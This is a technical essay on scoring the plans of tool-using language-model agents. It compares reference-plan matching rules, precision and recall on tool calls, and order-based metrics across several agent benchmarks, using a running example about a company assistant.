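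The benchmark has 327 tasks, 56 datatypes and 1,665 tools, and the shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine calls. Only 185 of the tools do useful work, and another 925 are decoys described as outdated or unreliable. The remaining 555 match the number of faulty replacements that Liu, Lin and colleagues built for a separate test, three for each working tool. Agents have to find tools through a search function and get at most 100 turns.

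### What PlanBench-XL measures and finds

Liu, Lin and colleagues measure whether an agent stays on a valid path. They take the datatypes its successful calls produced, compute the share that appear in any valid plan, and average this share over tasks. If the Lisbon agent's web search counts as producing a "web page" datatype, three of the agent's four datatypes were on a valid path, so it scores 75%.

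| Model | Accuracy | On-path precision | Turns per task | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 91.47% | 19.55 | 0.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 65.57% | 31.41 | 8.27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | 85.29% | 57.87 | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 72.92% | 22.92 | 6.28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.96% | 59.67% | 19.13 | 21.47% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.07% | 71.25% | 10.81 | 51.71% |

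GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini have almost the same on-path precision, but GPT-5.4 solved about 17 times as many tasks. The measure ignores failed calls, and more than half of GPT-5.4 Mini's calls were invalid. It also doesn't penalize stopping early, because it measures precision without recall. Because it pools all the valid plans, an agent that looks up the manager in both the directory and the chart still scores 100%. The measure is useful for spotting agents that make calls outside the valid plans, but it doesn't show whether an agent completed any one of them.

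Accuracy in this benchmark is also unusual because it is partly a trajectory score. An answer counts only if the agent obtained the requested datatype through a tool. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to find the payment method for a purchase. It instead found the default payment method on an order draft and answered "pm_9001", which happened to be the right value. The benchmark still marked the answer wrong, which seems fair because a customer's default card is not always the one they paid with.

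Having every valid plan also lets researchers see where failed runs went wrong. Liu, Lin and colleagues call a step a "progress call" if it yields a new value that at least one valid plan needs, so an agent can take any valid route without losing credit. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Across the four models they analyzed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, so the tool search was usually not the problem.

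The researchers could also block chosen routes knowing that a task was still solvable. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Replacement tools that returned nonsense without an error message hurt performance more than tools that openly failed.

These references are complete only because the researchers control the benchmark's entire environment, where every valid call returns exactly one value of a known type. A real mail search with the right sender and dates may return forty emails or none, and knowing the datatype doesn't guarantee that the approval is among them.

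### Which calls are really necessary

For each question in the chemistry benchmark, Liu, Jia and colleagues start with one plan and try to make sure that no shorter one exists, rather than listing every plan. If the plan has m calls, a program searches the tool graph for all paths of 1 to m − 1 calls. If any of these paths includes every tool that the task requires, the researchers rewrite or remove the task. The search is fast because no plan has more than seven calls.

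The filter can miss alternative plans because it doesn't check for different plans of the same length, or for shorter ones that skip a step the designers considered required. The test run that confirms each plan can't reveal other plans either, because the agent can use only that plan's tools.

Liu, Jia and colleagues accept that agents may still find a shorter solution, and they count the answer as correct when that happens. But their tool score is the share of expected tools that the agent used, so an agent that solves a four-tool task with three of the tools gets 75%. Such shortcuts may not be common. GPT-5.5 averaged only 4.76 rounds of calls on tasks expected to take six, but it answered just 31.8% of the six- and seven-round tasks correctly, so it probably skipped necessary steps more often than it found shortcuts.

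In *MobilePA-Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about their references. Their benchmark has 1,705 tasks for an assistant on a simulated phone with 212 tools. They found that the agent had access to every tool named in the reference calls, including in all 841 general tool-use tasks that have such calls. They point out that this doesn't show that the calls are necessary or that the references cover all valid solutions.

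A reference plan may work without being necessary, and even if some of its calls are necessary, other plans may also work. Scoring precision against the reference means assuming that calls outside it are mistakes, and scoring recall means assuming that calls inside it are needed. Showing that the plan works doesn't justify either assumption.

### The objection to fixed sequences

Anthropic objects to fixed sequences in its January 2026 guide because they penalize creative but valid routes that the designers missed. For example, an agent answering the Lisbon question could search the mail for "Lisbon office budget approved" without a sender and find a message from Maya Chen's manager with the job title in the signature. It would have the name and the figure after one call, but its recall against the three-call reference would be at most 0.33.

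Anthropic gives the example of its model Claude Opus 4.5 handling a flight booking in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but it failed the task. This shows that designers can overlook a solution, but it doesn't clearly favor grading outcomes over grading calls. τ²-bench checks the final state of a database as well as the agent's actions and messages, and a list of acceptable outcomes can be incomplete too.

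In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). The causes included wrong references and "trajectory lock-in", the paper's term for tying success to a scripted trajectory. They also included faults unrelated to reference plans, such as unreliable LLM judges, so 18.5% overstates the harm done by rigid references. The review took about 11 minutes of expert time per run, which is practical for an audit but not for every run of a large benchmark.

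In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman recommend strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution. They advise against requiring a rigid sequence for complex tasks where an agent may take an unexpected but correct path.

### Accepting several plans

The most direct approach is to accept every valid plan. PlanBench-XL shows that this works when the tools are fixed and their inputs and outputs are known exactly. It would also suit many office tasks, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund, that have few enough sensible plans for someone to list them all.

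Listing every acceptable plan doesn't work for open-ended search. A query is free text, so even one search can be worded in countless acceptable ways, and nobody could list every reasonable sequence of the 20 or more searches that a hard question can take. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) calls annotating every possible trajectory prohibitively expensive, even for ordinary tool-use tasks, and scores them without a reference instead.

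### Removing duplicate tools

An evaluator can instead change the test so that fewer plans are valid. If both the directory and the organization chart name the manager, removing the chart leaves only one way to find the name. This makes the reference plan more trustworthy with little downside, and it can also be good design. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* warns that overlapping tools can distract agents from efficient strategies.

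Real tool collections overlap, however, and choosing between similar tools is part of planning, so an agent that does well on the cleaned-up test may struggle with the tools it will actually have.

For search, this reply mostly fails because the duplication is in the documents rather than the tools. The manager's approval might appear in an email, in meeting minutes and in a spreadsheet. Removing search_docs would leave one tool, but many queries could still find the email, and the test would be much less like the assistant's real job. Removing the duplicate documents would work better, but someone would have to find them all first.

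### Keeping strict matching where order is a rule

Sometimes the order of calls is part of the task. A support agent should verify a customer's identity before it issues a refund, and skipping the check is an error even if the refund goes to the right customer. In such cases, departing from the required sequence is a violation, so strict matching is the right test.

Zhu and colleagues choose how to check each task before they run any model. For tasks with a fixed procedure, they check the calls, their parameters and, where it matters, their order. When a task has several valid routes, they check the final state of the phone's data instead.

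Zhu and colleagues also ran the same 200 tasks under two sets of rules. The strict rules required the agent to load a suitable "skill", a set of written instructions with its own tools, before it used any other tool. The flexible rules also let it use tools directly, and any valid solution counted. Qwen-3.8-Max followed the reference route in 98.0% of tasks under the strict rules and 82.0% under the flexible ones. The researchers don't count this drop against the model because it may only mean that the model found another way, though it would be a serious failure if the route were compulsory.

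Search calls rarely have to follow a set order, but rules can apply to particular calls. If the company forbids staff from typing the names of internal projects into public search engines, the Lisbon agent's web search breaks that rule whatever it returns. An evaluator can enforce the rule without specifying the rest of the plan.

### Requiring only the necessary calls

For search, the most promising approach is to list only the few calls that any acceptable solution must include. *AgentAbstain* does this with a set of critical calls C. A run completes the task if C ⊆ Π, where Π is the set of distinct calls the agent made, so the order of calls and any extra calls don't matter.

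Practical tests are often simple. Mullen and Gunderman give an example in which a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, and the test checks only that the agent called web search instead of answering from memory. Anthropic's sample grader for a coding agent requires the agent to read a file in the relevant folder, edit a file and run the tests.

It is hard to decide which calls are necessary. An agent can answer the Lisbon question without the seemingly essential directory lookup if it finds the manager's name in an email signature. For search, it is safer to define a critical call by what it returns than by its wording. The Lisbon reference could then require only one call, a search that returns the March approval, whatever the query. Collections with marked documents, like BrowseComp-Plus, make this possible on a large scale.

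Defining calls by their results makes the score depend on tool quality again, so the evaluator has to give all agents the same working retriever. An agent can also satisfy the rule by brute force, since one of fifty searches will probably find the right email. Limiting effort helps. For example, Anthropic's sample grader for a support agent requires the agent to finish within ten turns.

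## Scoring which tools were called

Some planning scores measure only an agent's decision about whether it needs a tool. Others compare the tools the agent called with those in the reference plan, and these scores can change a lot depending on how the evaluator counts repeated calls and averages over tools.

### Whether to search at all

Anthropic tested web search in Claude.ai with questions that needed a search, such as a request for the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" It wanted to stop the model from searching needlessly without making it worse at long research. Anthropic warns that testing only questions that need a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The team revised both the prompts and the tests many times to find the right balance.

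With both kinds of question, an evaluator can report how often the agent failed to search when it should have, and how often it searched when it shouldn't have. It is best to report the two rates separately, because a combined score can hide one kind of error. If 90 of 100 test questions need a search, an agent that always searches makes the right decision 90% of the time, even though it searches unnecessarily on all of the other 10.

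Deciding which questions need a search is harder. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) compares textbook questions with questions from a single day's market report that no model saw in training. Even with this comparison, the study found that part of a model's apparent self-knowledge is sensitivity to how a question is worded. A word like "today" might prompt a search regardless of what the model knows.

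*SAAS* (2026) decides which searches were unnecessary separately for each model. A search counts as unnecessary if the model can answer the question correctly without it. The paper also checks individual queries, and treats a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents. Judging each model by what it already knows is fairer to models that know less, but it judges the decision to search with hindsight. A model that is only 60% sure of an answer has good reason to search, even if the answer turns out to be right. In the Lisbon example, a model might correctly remember who Maya Chen's manager was last year, but a careful assistant would still check the directory.

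Agents can also stop searching too soon. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses an LLM judge to decide whether an agent answered when it should have searched again. The judge is instructed not to count this error when the final answer is correct, so an agent that guessed the Lisbon budget correctly without searching would not be penalized for it. The score therefore depends partly on answer accuracy, even though it is supposed to measure planning.

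Needless calls are common. Models in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) used a tool 0.93 times on average on simple problems. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones, so a balanced test should probably include some unanswerable questions too.

### A rate that includes success

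Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, measure the decision to use a tool for agents that operate a computer. At each step, the agent can either click and type as a person would or call a tool, and there are 158 tools in all. Reviewers judged that a tool would make the work substantially more efficient in 250 of the 361 tasks, and that no tool would in the other 111. The tool invocation rate is

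TIR = (n₁ + n₀) / (N₁ + N₀)

N₁ is the number of tasks where a tool helps, and n₁ is the number of those in which the agent used a tool and completed the task. N₀ is the number of tasks where no tool helps, and n₀ is the number of those that the agent completed without one.

Since only completed tasks count, the rate cannot exceed accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate, 36.3%, which Jia and colleagues describe as relatively low. But it completed only 43.3% of the tasks, so it made the choice the reviewers favored in 84% of the tasks it completed. The last two columns below show the published rates divided by accuracy, for runs of up to 50 steps.

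| Model | Accuracy | TIR | Used a tool, of completed tasks where one helps | Used no tool, of completed tasks where none helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.3% | 36.3% | 83% | 85% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 38.4% | 29.0% | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.2% | 21.5% | 79% | 82% |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.2% | 21.0% | 86% | 73% |

The combined rate doesn't show that Seed1.5-VL used too few tools and o3 used too many. The new columns are also biased, because an agent that chooses a helpful tool is more likely to complete the task, and only completed tasks are counted. It would be better to count the agent's choice in every task, whether or not it succeeded. Jia and colleagues also report that models with a higher rate tend to be more accurate, but the formula itself produces some of that correlation.

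### Precision and recall on tool names

When an agent has to choose between several tools, evaluators usually use precision (matched calls / calls made) and recall (matched calls / calls in the reference plan). The simplest rule is that two calls match if they name the same tool. The Lisbon agent called search_people, web_search, search_docs and search_email, and the reference plan has all of these except web_search. The agent's precision is therefore 3/4 and its recall is 3/3. The missing end date doesn't affect either number because parameters are scored separately.

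Some papers report only recall, the share of necessary tools that the agent called. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) does this for agents it trains to try tools out. Recall suits this method because it doesn't penalize the trial calls. But the paper also suggests that its training helps the model eliminate irrelevant tools, which recall doesn't measure.

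### Counting repeated calls

If the Lisbon agent repeats its email search four times with slightly different wording, making eight calls in total, its precision depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sets of tools, ignoring repeats | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| Count every call, and let several calls match the same reference call | 7/8 | 3/3 |
| Count every call, and let each reference call match only once | 3/8 | 3/3 |

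Under the second rule, the agent improves its precision by repeating a call, which is clearly wrong. *ARCHER* (2026), which scores calls to a calculator, uses a similar rule and counts a call as correct if any required call matches it. It limits the problem by also requiring the two calls to have the same position in the trajectory. Comparing only tool names does not limit the problem in this way.

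Comparing sets of tools is simple, but it hides both missing and unnecessary repeat calls. If the reference plan had a second email search, for changes made after March, an agent that searched the mail only once would still have a recall of 3/3. Counting each call separately would give 3/4.

*LAMMI-Pathology* (Su and Wang, 2026) compares sets of tools and reports repetition separately, as a redundancy rate. This is the share of all pairs of calls in a trajectory in which both calls went to the same tool with very similar inputs. On one of the paper's datasets, two agents had almost the same F1 for the sets of tools they called, 0.436 and 0.427, but their redundancy rates were 0.355 and 0.036.

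The redundancy rate is hard to interpret, though, because it counts pairs of calls rather than individual calls. An agent that makes five different calls twice each has 45 pairs, of which five are redundant, so its rate is 11% even though half of its calls were repeats. The share of calls that repeat an earlier one would be easier to understand.

### How M³-Bench pairs calls

Matching each reference call only once is the best of the three rules, but it requires a way to choose the pairs when an agent calls the same tool several times. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, do this for tasks that start from an image, such as finding the prices of the products on a shelf. Their method has five steps:

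1. Write each call as a line of text with the tool's name and its parameters.
2. Turn each line into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two calls is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
3. Group the calls by tool, so that an email search can only match another email search.
4. Give each possible pair a cost of 1 minus its similarity. If the similarity is below 0.6, the cost is a fixed penalty instead.
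5. Find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost in each group, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. Then discard any pair with a similarity below 0.6.

The fifth step matters when one of the agent's calls resembles two reference calls. Suppose the Lisbon reference has two email searches, and the agent's two searches have these invented similarities to them:

| Reference search | Agent's first search | Agent's second search |
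|---|---|---|
| The March approval | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Later changes to the budget | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Taking the most similar pair first would match the March search with the agent's first search. The remaining pair has a similarity of only 0.50, so the agent would get one match. With a penalty of 1, that pairing totals 0.10 + 1 = 1.10. The other pairing totals only 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, so the algorithm chooses it and the agent gets two matches.

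To set the threshold, the researchers asked 30 people who work with such tools to sort 40 pairs of calls by how closely they corresponded, then chose the values that best fitted the majority's judgments. The pairing also ignores when each call happened, so if an agent corrects a failed call later, the corrected call can still match, though the failed one lowers precision.

Zhou and colleagues add up the matches over all tasks before dividing, so tasks with many calls count for more. The table shows eight of the models they tested, all from 2025. F1 is calculated from the two columns before it.

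| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.449 | 0.501 | 0.47 | 6.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.397 | 0.454 | 0.42 | 7.12 |
| Grok 4 | 0.387 | 0.465 | 0.42 | 7.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.361 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.264 | 0.627 | 0.37 | 14.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.480 | 0.193 | 0.28 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.103 | 0.287 | 0.15 | 17.97 |
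| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.10 | 12.30 |

The reference trajectories average 6.3 calls. GPT-5 made more than twice as many and found the most reference calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer than three and had the highest precision. GPT-5 ranks fifth by F1 but first by the benchmark's overall score, partly because that score multiplies several of its other components by recall.

I would give more weight to recall if the tools only look things up, since an extra search usually does little harm. If the tools send messages or book flights, precision matters much more.

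The references also make low precision look worse than it is. To produce each reference, one language model solved the task and a second removed the failed and unnecessary calls from the trajectory. An agent new to the task can't predict which of its calls will be unnecessary, so even a very good one would probably make more calls than the reference has.

### Scores for each tool

Developers can see which tool an agent is misusing by computing precision and recall for each tool separately, rather than across all tools at once. Tool-specific precision is the share of the agent's calls to a tool that also appear in the reference plans. Tool-specific recall is the share of the reference plans' calls to that tool that the agent made.

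Take an invented test set for the company assistant in which only two tools matter:

| Tool | Calls needed | Calls made | Calls matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web_search | 5 | 12 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| search_email | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Both together | 17 | 18 | 10 | 10/18 = 0.56 | 10/17 = 0.59 |

The agent overuses web search and underuses email search. All its email searches were right, but it made only half of those it needed. The pooled scores in the last row don't show this because the extra web searches offset the missing email searches, so the agent made 18 calls in total when it needed 17.

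Averaging the scores across tools doesn't help much. Average precision is (0.33 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.67 and average recall is (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65. These are higher than the pooled scores because averaging weights the email tool's perfect precision and the web tool's poor precision equally, although the agent called the web tool twice as often.

A second agent shows how misleading both summaries can be:

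| Tool | Calls needed | Calls made | Calls matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web_search | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| search_email | 12 | 13 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

This agent calls each tool about as often as it should, but often at the wrong time. Its pooled scores are the same as the first agent's, 10/18 and 10/17, but its averages over tools are lower, at 0.57 and 0.59. The first agent might be much easier to fix, perhaps by changing the email tool's description to mention budgets and approvals.

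Tool-specific scores need a fair number of test cases. The reference plans include only five web searches, so one more match would raise recall for that tool from 0.80 to 1.00. Precision is undefined for a tool that the agent never called, and recall is undefined for a tool that no task needs. The formulas in *ARCHER* avoid dividing by zero by setting the denominator to at least 1, so they give 0 in these cases. An agent that rightly calls no tools on a question that needs none would then score 0 for both. It is safer to leave such cases out and use the separate test of whether to search.

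### Tool sets in ATP-Bench

*ATP-Bench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of tools on a much larger scale. Its 7,702 questions need answers that mix text with images, such as a recipe with pictures for some steps. A model writes the text and plans where each image should come from. It has five tools, which let it cite a supplied image, edit one, search the web for one, generate one or draw a chart with code. The main evaluation doesn't run the tools. Fifteen annotators reviewed the tool calls in the reference answers.

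The last column below comes from a separate check that did not use the references. An LLM judge accepted a call only if it was necessary, used the right tool and parameters, and was in the right place and format.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.30% | 79.63% | 81.21% | 81.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.05% | 79.95% | 80.71% | 73.86% |
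| Grok-4.1 | 85.86% | 81.69% | 80.68% | 71.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.64% | 78.15% | 80.49% | 75.77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.87% | 72.28% | 76.53% | 39.13% |
| GPT-5 | 91.42% | 69.81% | 76.37% | 69.23% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 85.93% | 73.31% | 75.58% | 63.93% |
| GPT-4o | 80.16% | 61.31% | 67.12% | 61.63% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 12.42% | 13.58% | 11.98% | 18.34% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.00% | 3.82% | 4.13% | 10.12% |

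GPT-5 had the highest precision but only the seventh-highest recall, which fits the finding that it rarely used anything except the supplied images. Grok-4.1 used the widest range of tools and had the highest recall. InternVL3.5-14B's score probably has little to do with its choice of tools, because many of its calls seem to have been badly formatted.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 have nearly the same F1, but the judge accepted 39% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calls and 69% of GPT-5's. A model can call the right tools and still put the images in the wrong places or request the wrong ones. Comparing sets is also a fairly lenient test when there are only five tools. The models whose tool use Liu, Qian and colleagues broke down cited a supplied image in over 90% of answers. If most reference answers do the same, which seems likely, a model can get one correct match in most answers just by always citing a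 supplied image.

The researchers also report how often each model used each tool and how many of those calls the judge accepted. The acceptance rate is close to tool-specific precision, except that a judge replaces the reference plan. By this measure, Qwen3-VL-Plus did well with web search and image generation but much worse with editing and code. The usage rate is less informative, because low use of the code tool could mean either that a model fails to call it when needed or that few questions need a chart.

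### What an extra call means

A call outside the reference plan lowers precision even if it is a sensible check or a valid alternative. Three agents with slightly different plans for the Lisbon question show how badly the scores can separate these cases:

| What the agent does | Precision | Recall | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference plan and also searches the web | 3/4 | 3/3 | Waste |
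| Follows the reference plan and also searches the mail for later changes | 3/4 | 3/3 | A sensible check |
| Uses a searchable organization chart instead of the directory | 2/3 | 2/3 | A valid alternative |

The wasteful agent and the careful one get the same score. The third gets the lowest, because replacing a call adds an unmatched call and leaves a reference call unmatched. *ATP-Bench* has similar cases. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower in the rain, a model could search for a photograph or generate an image. Several models changed which tool they tended to choose when the researchers changed how the prompt described the two tools.

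In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure waste directly by counting the calls an agent makes beyond what a person would need. Their benchmark has 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese. Human annotators played the assistant in each task, and the researchers used the median number of tool calls the annotators made as that task's reference level. The average reference level is 7.5 calls. They set a similar level for the number of messages to the user.

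Of 496 successful runs, 71.2% made more tool calls than the reference number. This isn't a fair estimate of how often agents in general make extra calls, because the researchers chose these runs for comparisons that would include different amounts of effort. The reference number is also a median, so some of the human annotators may have exceeded it.

Some of the extra calls were clearly wasteful. In one run, a model made 25 calls to book a ride to a McDonald's, 18 more than the reference level. It searched for five wrong places before using the destination it had been given, and it retried bookings. But Han and colleagues point out that an agent that makes extra calls to check travel times to several pickup points before booking is more likely to meet the user's needs than one that guesses.

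To find out how much extra effort bothers people, the researchers asked annotators which of two successful runs was more efficient. They used the answers to fit a score:

score = success × 0.88ᵃ × 0.78ᵇ

Success is 1 or 0, a is the number of extra tool calls, and b is the number of extra messages to the user. Each extra call lowers the score of a successful run by about 12%, and each extra message by about 22%. The 18 extra calls in the McDonald's run would reduce its score to about 0.11 even without extra messages.

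On new tasks, the score agreed with the annotators in 90.6% of the pairs where the number of extra messages differed. In the 22 pairs where only the number of extra tool calls differed, it agreed in 50%. The annotators preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 of these pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11.

The annotators don't seem to have been choosing at random, since a second annotator who judged 23 pairs of this kind agreed with the first on 78.3% of them. People can often tell whether an extra call was useful by reading the transcript, but not from the number of calls alone. The sample is small and comes from one kind of service, so the exact figures may not carry over to search agents. Still, the result is a good reason not to rank agents by small differences in precision. An evaluator could use precision to find runs with extra calls, then have a person or an LLM judge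 read those calls and decide which were wasteful.

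## Scoring the order of calls and the plan as a whole

Precision and recall on tool names don't measure whether the calls are in the right order or how often an agent gets a complete plan right.

### Match modes in evaluation software

Some evaluation software has built-in rules for passing or failing a whole trajectory. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes three: exact match, in-order match and any-order match. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has the same three. LangChain, an open-source platform for building agents, has four modes called strict, unordered, superset and subset.

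The table applies these rules to four trajectories for the Lisbon question, comparing tool names only. A is the directory lookup, B the email search, C the document search and W a web search. The reference is the list A, B, C. The Lisbon agent's trajectory was A, W, C, B.

| Google | LangChain | Rule | A, W, C, B | A, C, B | A, B, W, C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Strict | Same calls, same order, no extras | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
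| In-order | – | All reference calls in order, extras allowed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order | Superset | All reference calls, extras allowed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| – | Unordered | Same calls in any order, no extras | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| – | Subset | No calls outside the reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Lisbon agent fails in-order match only because the reference lists the email search before the document search. It would pass against the equally good list A, C, B. Subset mode is lenient in a different way, since it also passes an agent that looks up the manager and then stops. An agent can score well on any-order match, as on recall, by calling everything, so it is best to report precision as well.

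Most of these rules compare parameters as well as names. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if they have the same parameters. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, exact match fails a trajectory for any difference in tool name, parameters or order. The guide is less explicit about the other two modes, but they check for the expected tool calls, which presumably include their parameters. Google Cloud's example trajectories also store each tool's inputs. If parameters are compared, the Lisbon agent would fail every mode, because it reworded the document query and left the end date off the email search.

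ADK recommends any-order match for an agent that issues, say, five search queries whose order doesn't matter. This works only if the comparison accepts reworded queries.

Checking parameters also catches many ordering mistakes. For example, an agent that searches the mail before the directory doesn't yet have the manager's name to put in the "from" field. A separate check on order is therefore mainly useful when the order is required, as in LangChain's example of looking up a policy before authorizing an action.

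ADK uses exact match by default. It scores each request in a conversation 1 or 0 and averages the scores, so an agent that makes one unexpected call in a four-request conversation gets 0.75. Exact match is reasonable for regression testing, where a developer wants to know whether an update changed the agent's behavior at all, but it is much too strict for comparing different agents on open-ended search.

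### Partial credit for order

Several measures give partial credit instead. Let m be the number of calls the agent made and n the number in the reference list. In the Lisbon example, m = 4 and n = 3.

**Longest common subsequence.** This is the longest series of calls that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. The Lisbon agent's trajectory shares A, B with the reference, and also A, C, but not all three in order, so the length L is 2. Dividing by the length of each list gives versions of recall and precision that take order into account:

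recall = L / n = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

precision = L / m = 2/4 = 0.50

F1 = 2L / (m + n) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

**Normalized edit distance** is the smallest number of edits that turn the agent's list into the reference, divided by the length of the longer list. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one call. Turning A, W, C, B into A, B, C takes two edits, replacing W with B and deleting the final B, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.50. Lower is better, unlike with the other measures.

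**Edge F1.** An edge is an arrow from one call to another, and edge F1 is the usual F1 computed on arrows instead of calls. The result depends on what an arrow means:

| Meaning of an edge | Reference | Lisbon agent | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second call uses the first call's output | A → B, A → C | A → C, A → B | 1 |
| The second call comes directly after the first | A → B, B → C | A → W, W → C, C → B | 0 |

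With data-flow edges, the agent gets full marks because both searches used the manager's name from the directory. The extra web search doesn't lower the score because it neither used another call's output nor supplied anything to another call, so an evaluator also needs to score the calls themselves. With adjacent-call edges, the same trajectory scores zero because the extra search breaks one edge and the harmless swap breaks the other.

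Measures that require an unbroken run of calls have the same problem. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) compares two plans by squaring the length of their longest shared consecutive run and dividing by the product of the plans' lengths. The Lisbon agent shares no run longer than one call with the reference, so the similarity is 1²/(4 × 3) ≈ 0.08. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses runs both with and without gaps, and gives more weight to unbroken ones because they are harder to achieve. Favoring unbroken runs makes sense for a puzzle in which each move sets up the next, but for search, where an extra lookup usually does little harm, allowing gaps seems better.

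### T-Eval and TaskBench

Two benchmarks from late 2023 introduced much of this to tool-using language models. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the longest common subsequence. Each model wrote out all its calls for a query without running them. T-Eval then paired them with similar reference calls, much as M³-Bench does, and based the score on the longest series of pairs in the right order.

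The benchmark scores planning separately from five other abilities, such as choosing the next tool and filling in its parameters. It has 23,305 test cases, drawn from 553 solutions that use 15 tools. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025), which used the benchmark, reports an average of 5.8 calls per query.

When they wrote their plans as plain text, GPT-4 scored 88.9 for planning and GPT-3.5 scored 86.6, so the test hardly separated them even in 2023. GPT-3.5 also produced the reference solutions that people then checked, which may have raised its score.

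The format of the plan mattered much more for weaker models. LLaMA2-7B's score fell from 47.0 to 9.1 when it had to write its plan in JSON. *ToLeaP* (2025) later reran the benchmark and found that JSON can raise a score as well as lower it. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored about 65 in plain text, but in JSON the general model dropped to 48.26 and the one specialized for code rose to 81.18. A planning score in one format therefore partly measures how well the model writes that format.

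TaskBench scores plans as graphs. Shen and colleagues sampled part of a graph of tools and had GPT-4 write a user request that would need those tools. The model under test then had to reconstruct the sampled graph from the request. They computed F1 for the tools (node F1) and for the arrows between them (edge F1), and added edit distance for plans that form a simple chain.

The meaning of an arrow varies within the benchmark. For Hugging Face tools (AI models for jobs such as captioning an image) and multimedia tools, it means that one tool's output has the right type to be another's input. For daily-life services such as shopping, it mostly means that one call comes after another. GPT-4's results show how much this can matter:

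| Tools | Meaning of an edge | Node F1, chains | Edge F1, chains | Edge F1, branching plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Data flow | 80.79 | 55.73 | 56.39 |
| Multimedia | Data flow | 89.70 | 69.29 | 71.64 |
| Daily life | Order in time | 97.06 | 83.47 | 42.01 |

With data-flow edges, GPT-4 did about as well on branching plans as on chains. With time-order edges, its score fell by half on branching plans, although it still chose the right tools (node F1 was 96.41). All ten models scored lower on branching daily-life plans than on chains, probably because any two daily-life tools can follow each other in the tool graph, so the tools themselves don't indicate where the edges should go. The wording of a request can show the order of a chain, but the order of a branching plan is more open to interpretation.

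Shen and colleagues conclude from the gap between node and edge scores that understanding how tools relate is harder than identifying them. But some gap would exist anyway, because an edge is right only if the tools at both ends are. If GPT-4 chose about 81% of the Hugging Face tools correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get both ends right about 0.81² ≈ 65% of the time, even if it understood perfectly how the tools connect. Its actual edge score on chains was 55.73, so about ten of the 25 points would come from connecting tools wrongly. The same rough calculation leaves about 11 points for each of the other two sets of tools.

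Later scores are often less forgiving. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026), which tests plans for robots, scores content and order separately and combines them with a chosen weight α:

score = (1 − α) × content + α × order

Each missing or surplus step adds a zero to the list of scores. The measure that this one builds on did not penalize surplus steps. Scored by tool names, the Lisbon agent's list would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. The benchmark also includes instructions that no robot could carry out, and a model gets full marks on those only if it declares the task infeasible instead of writing a plan.

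### What counts as a correct plan

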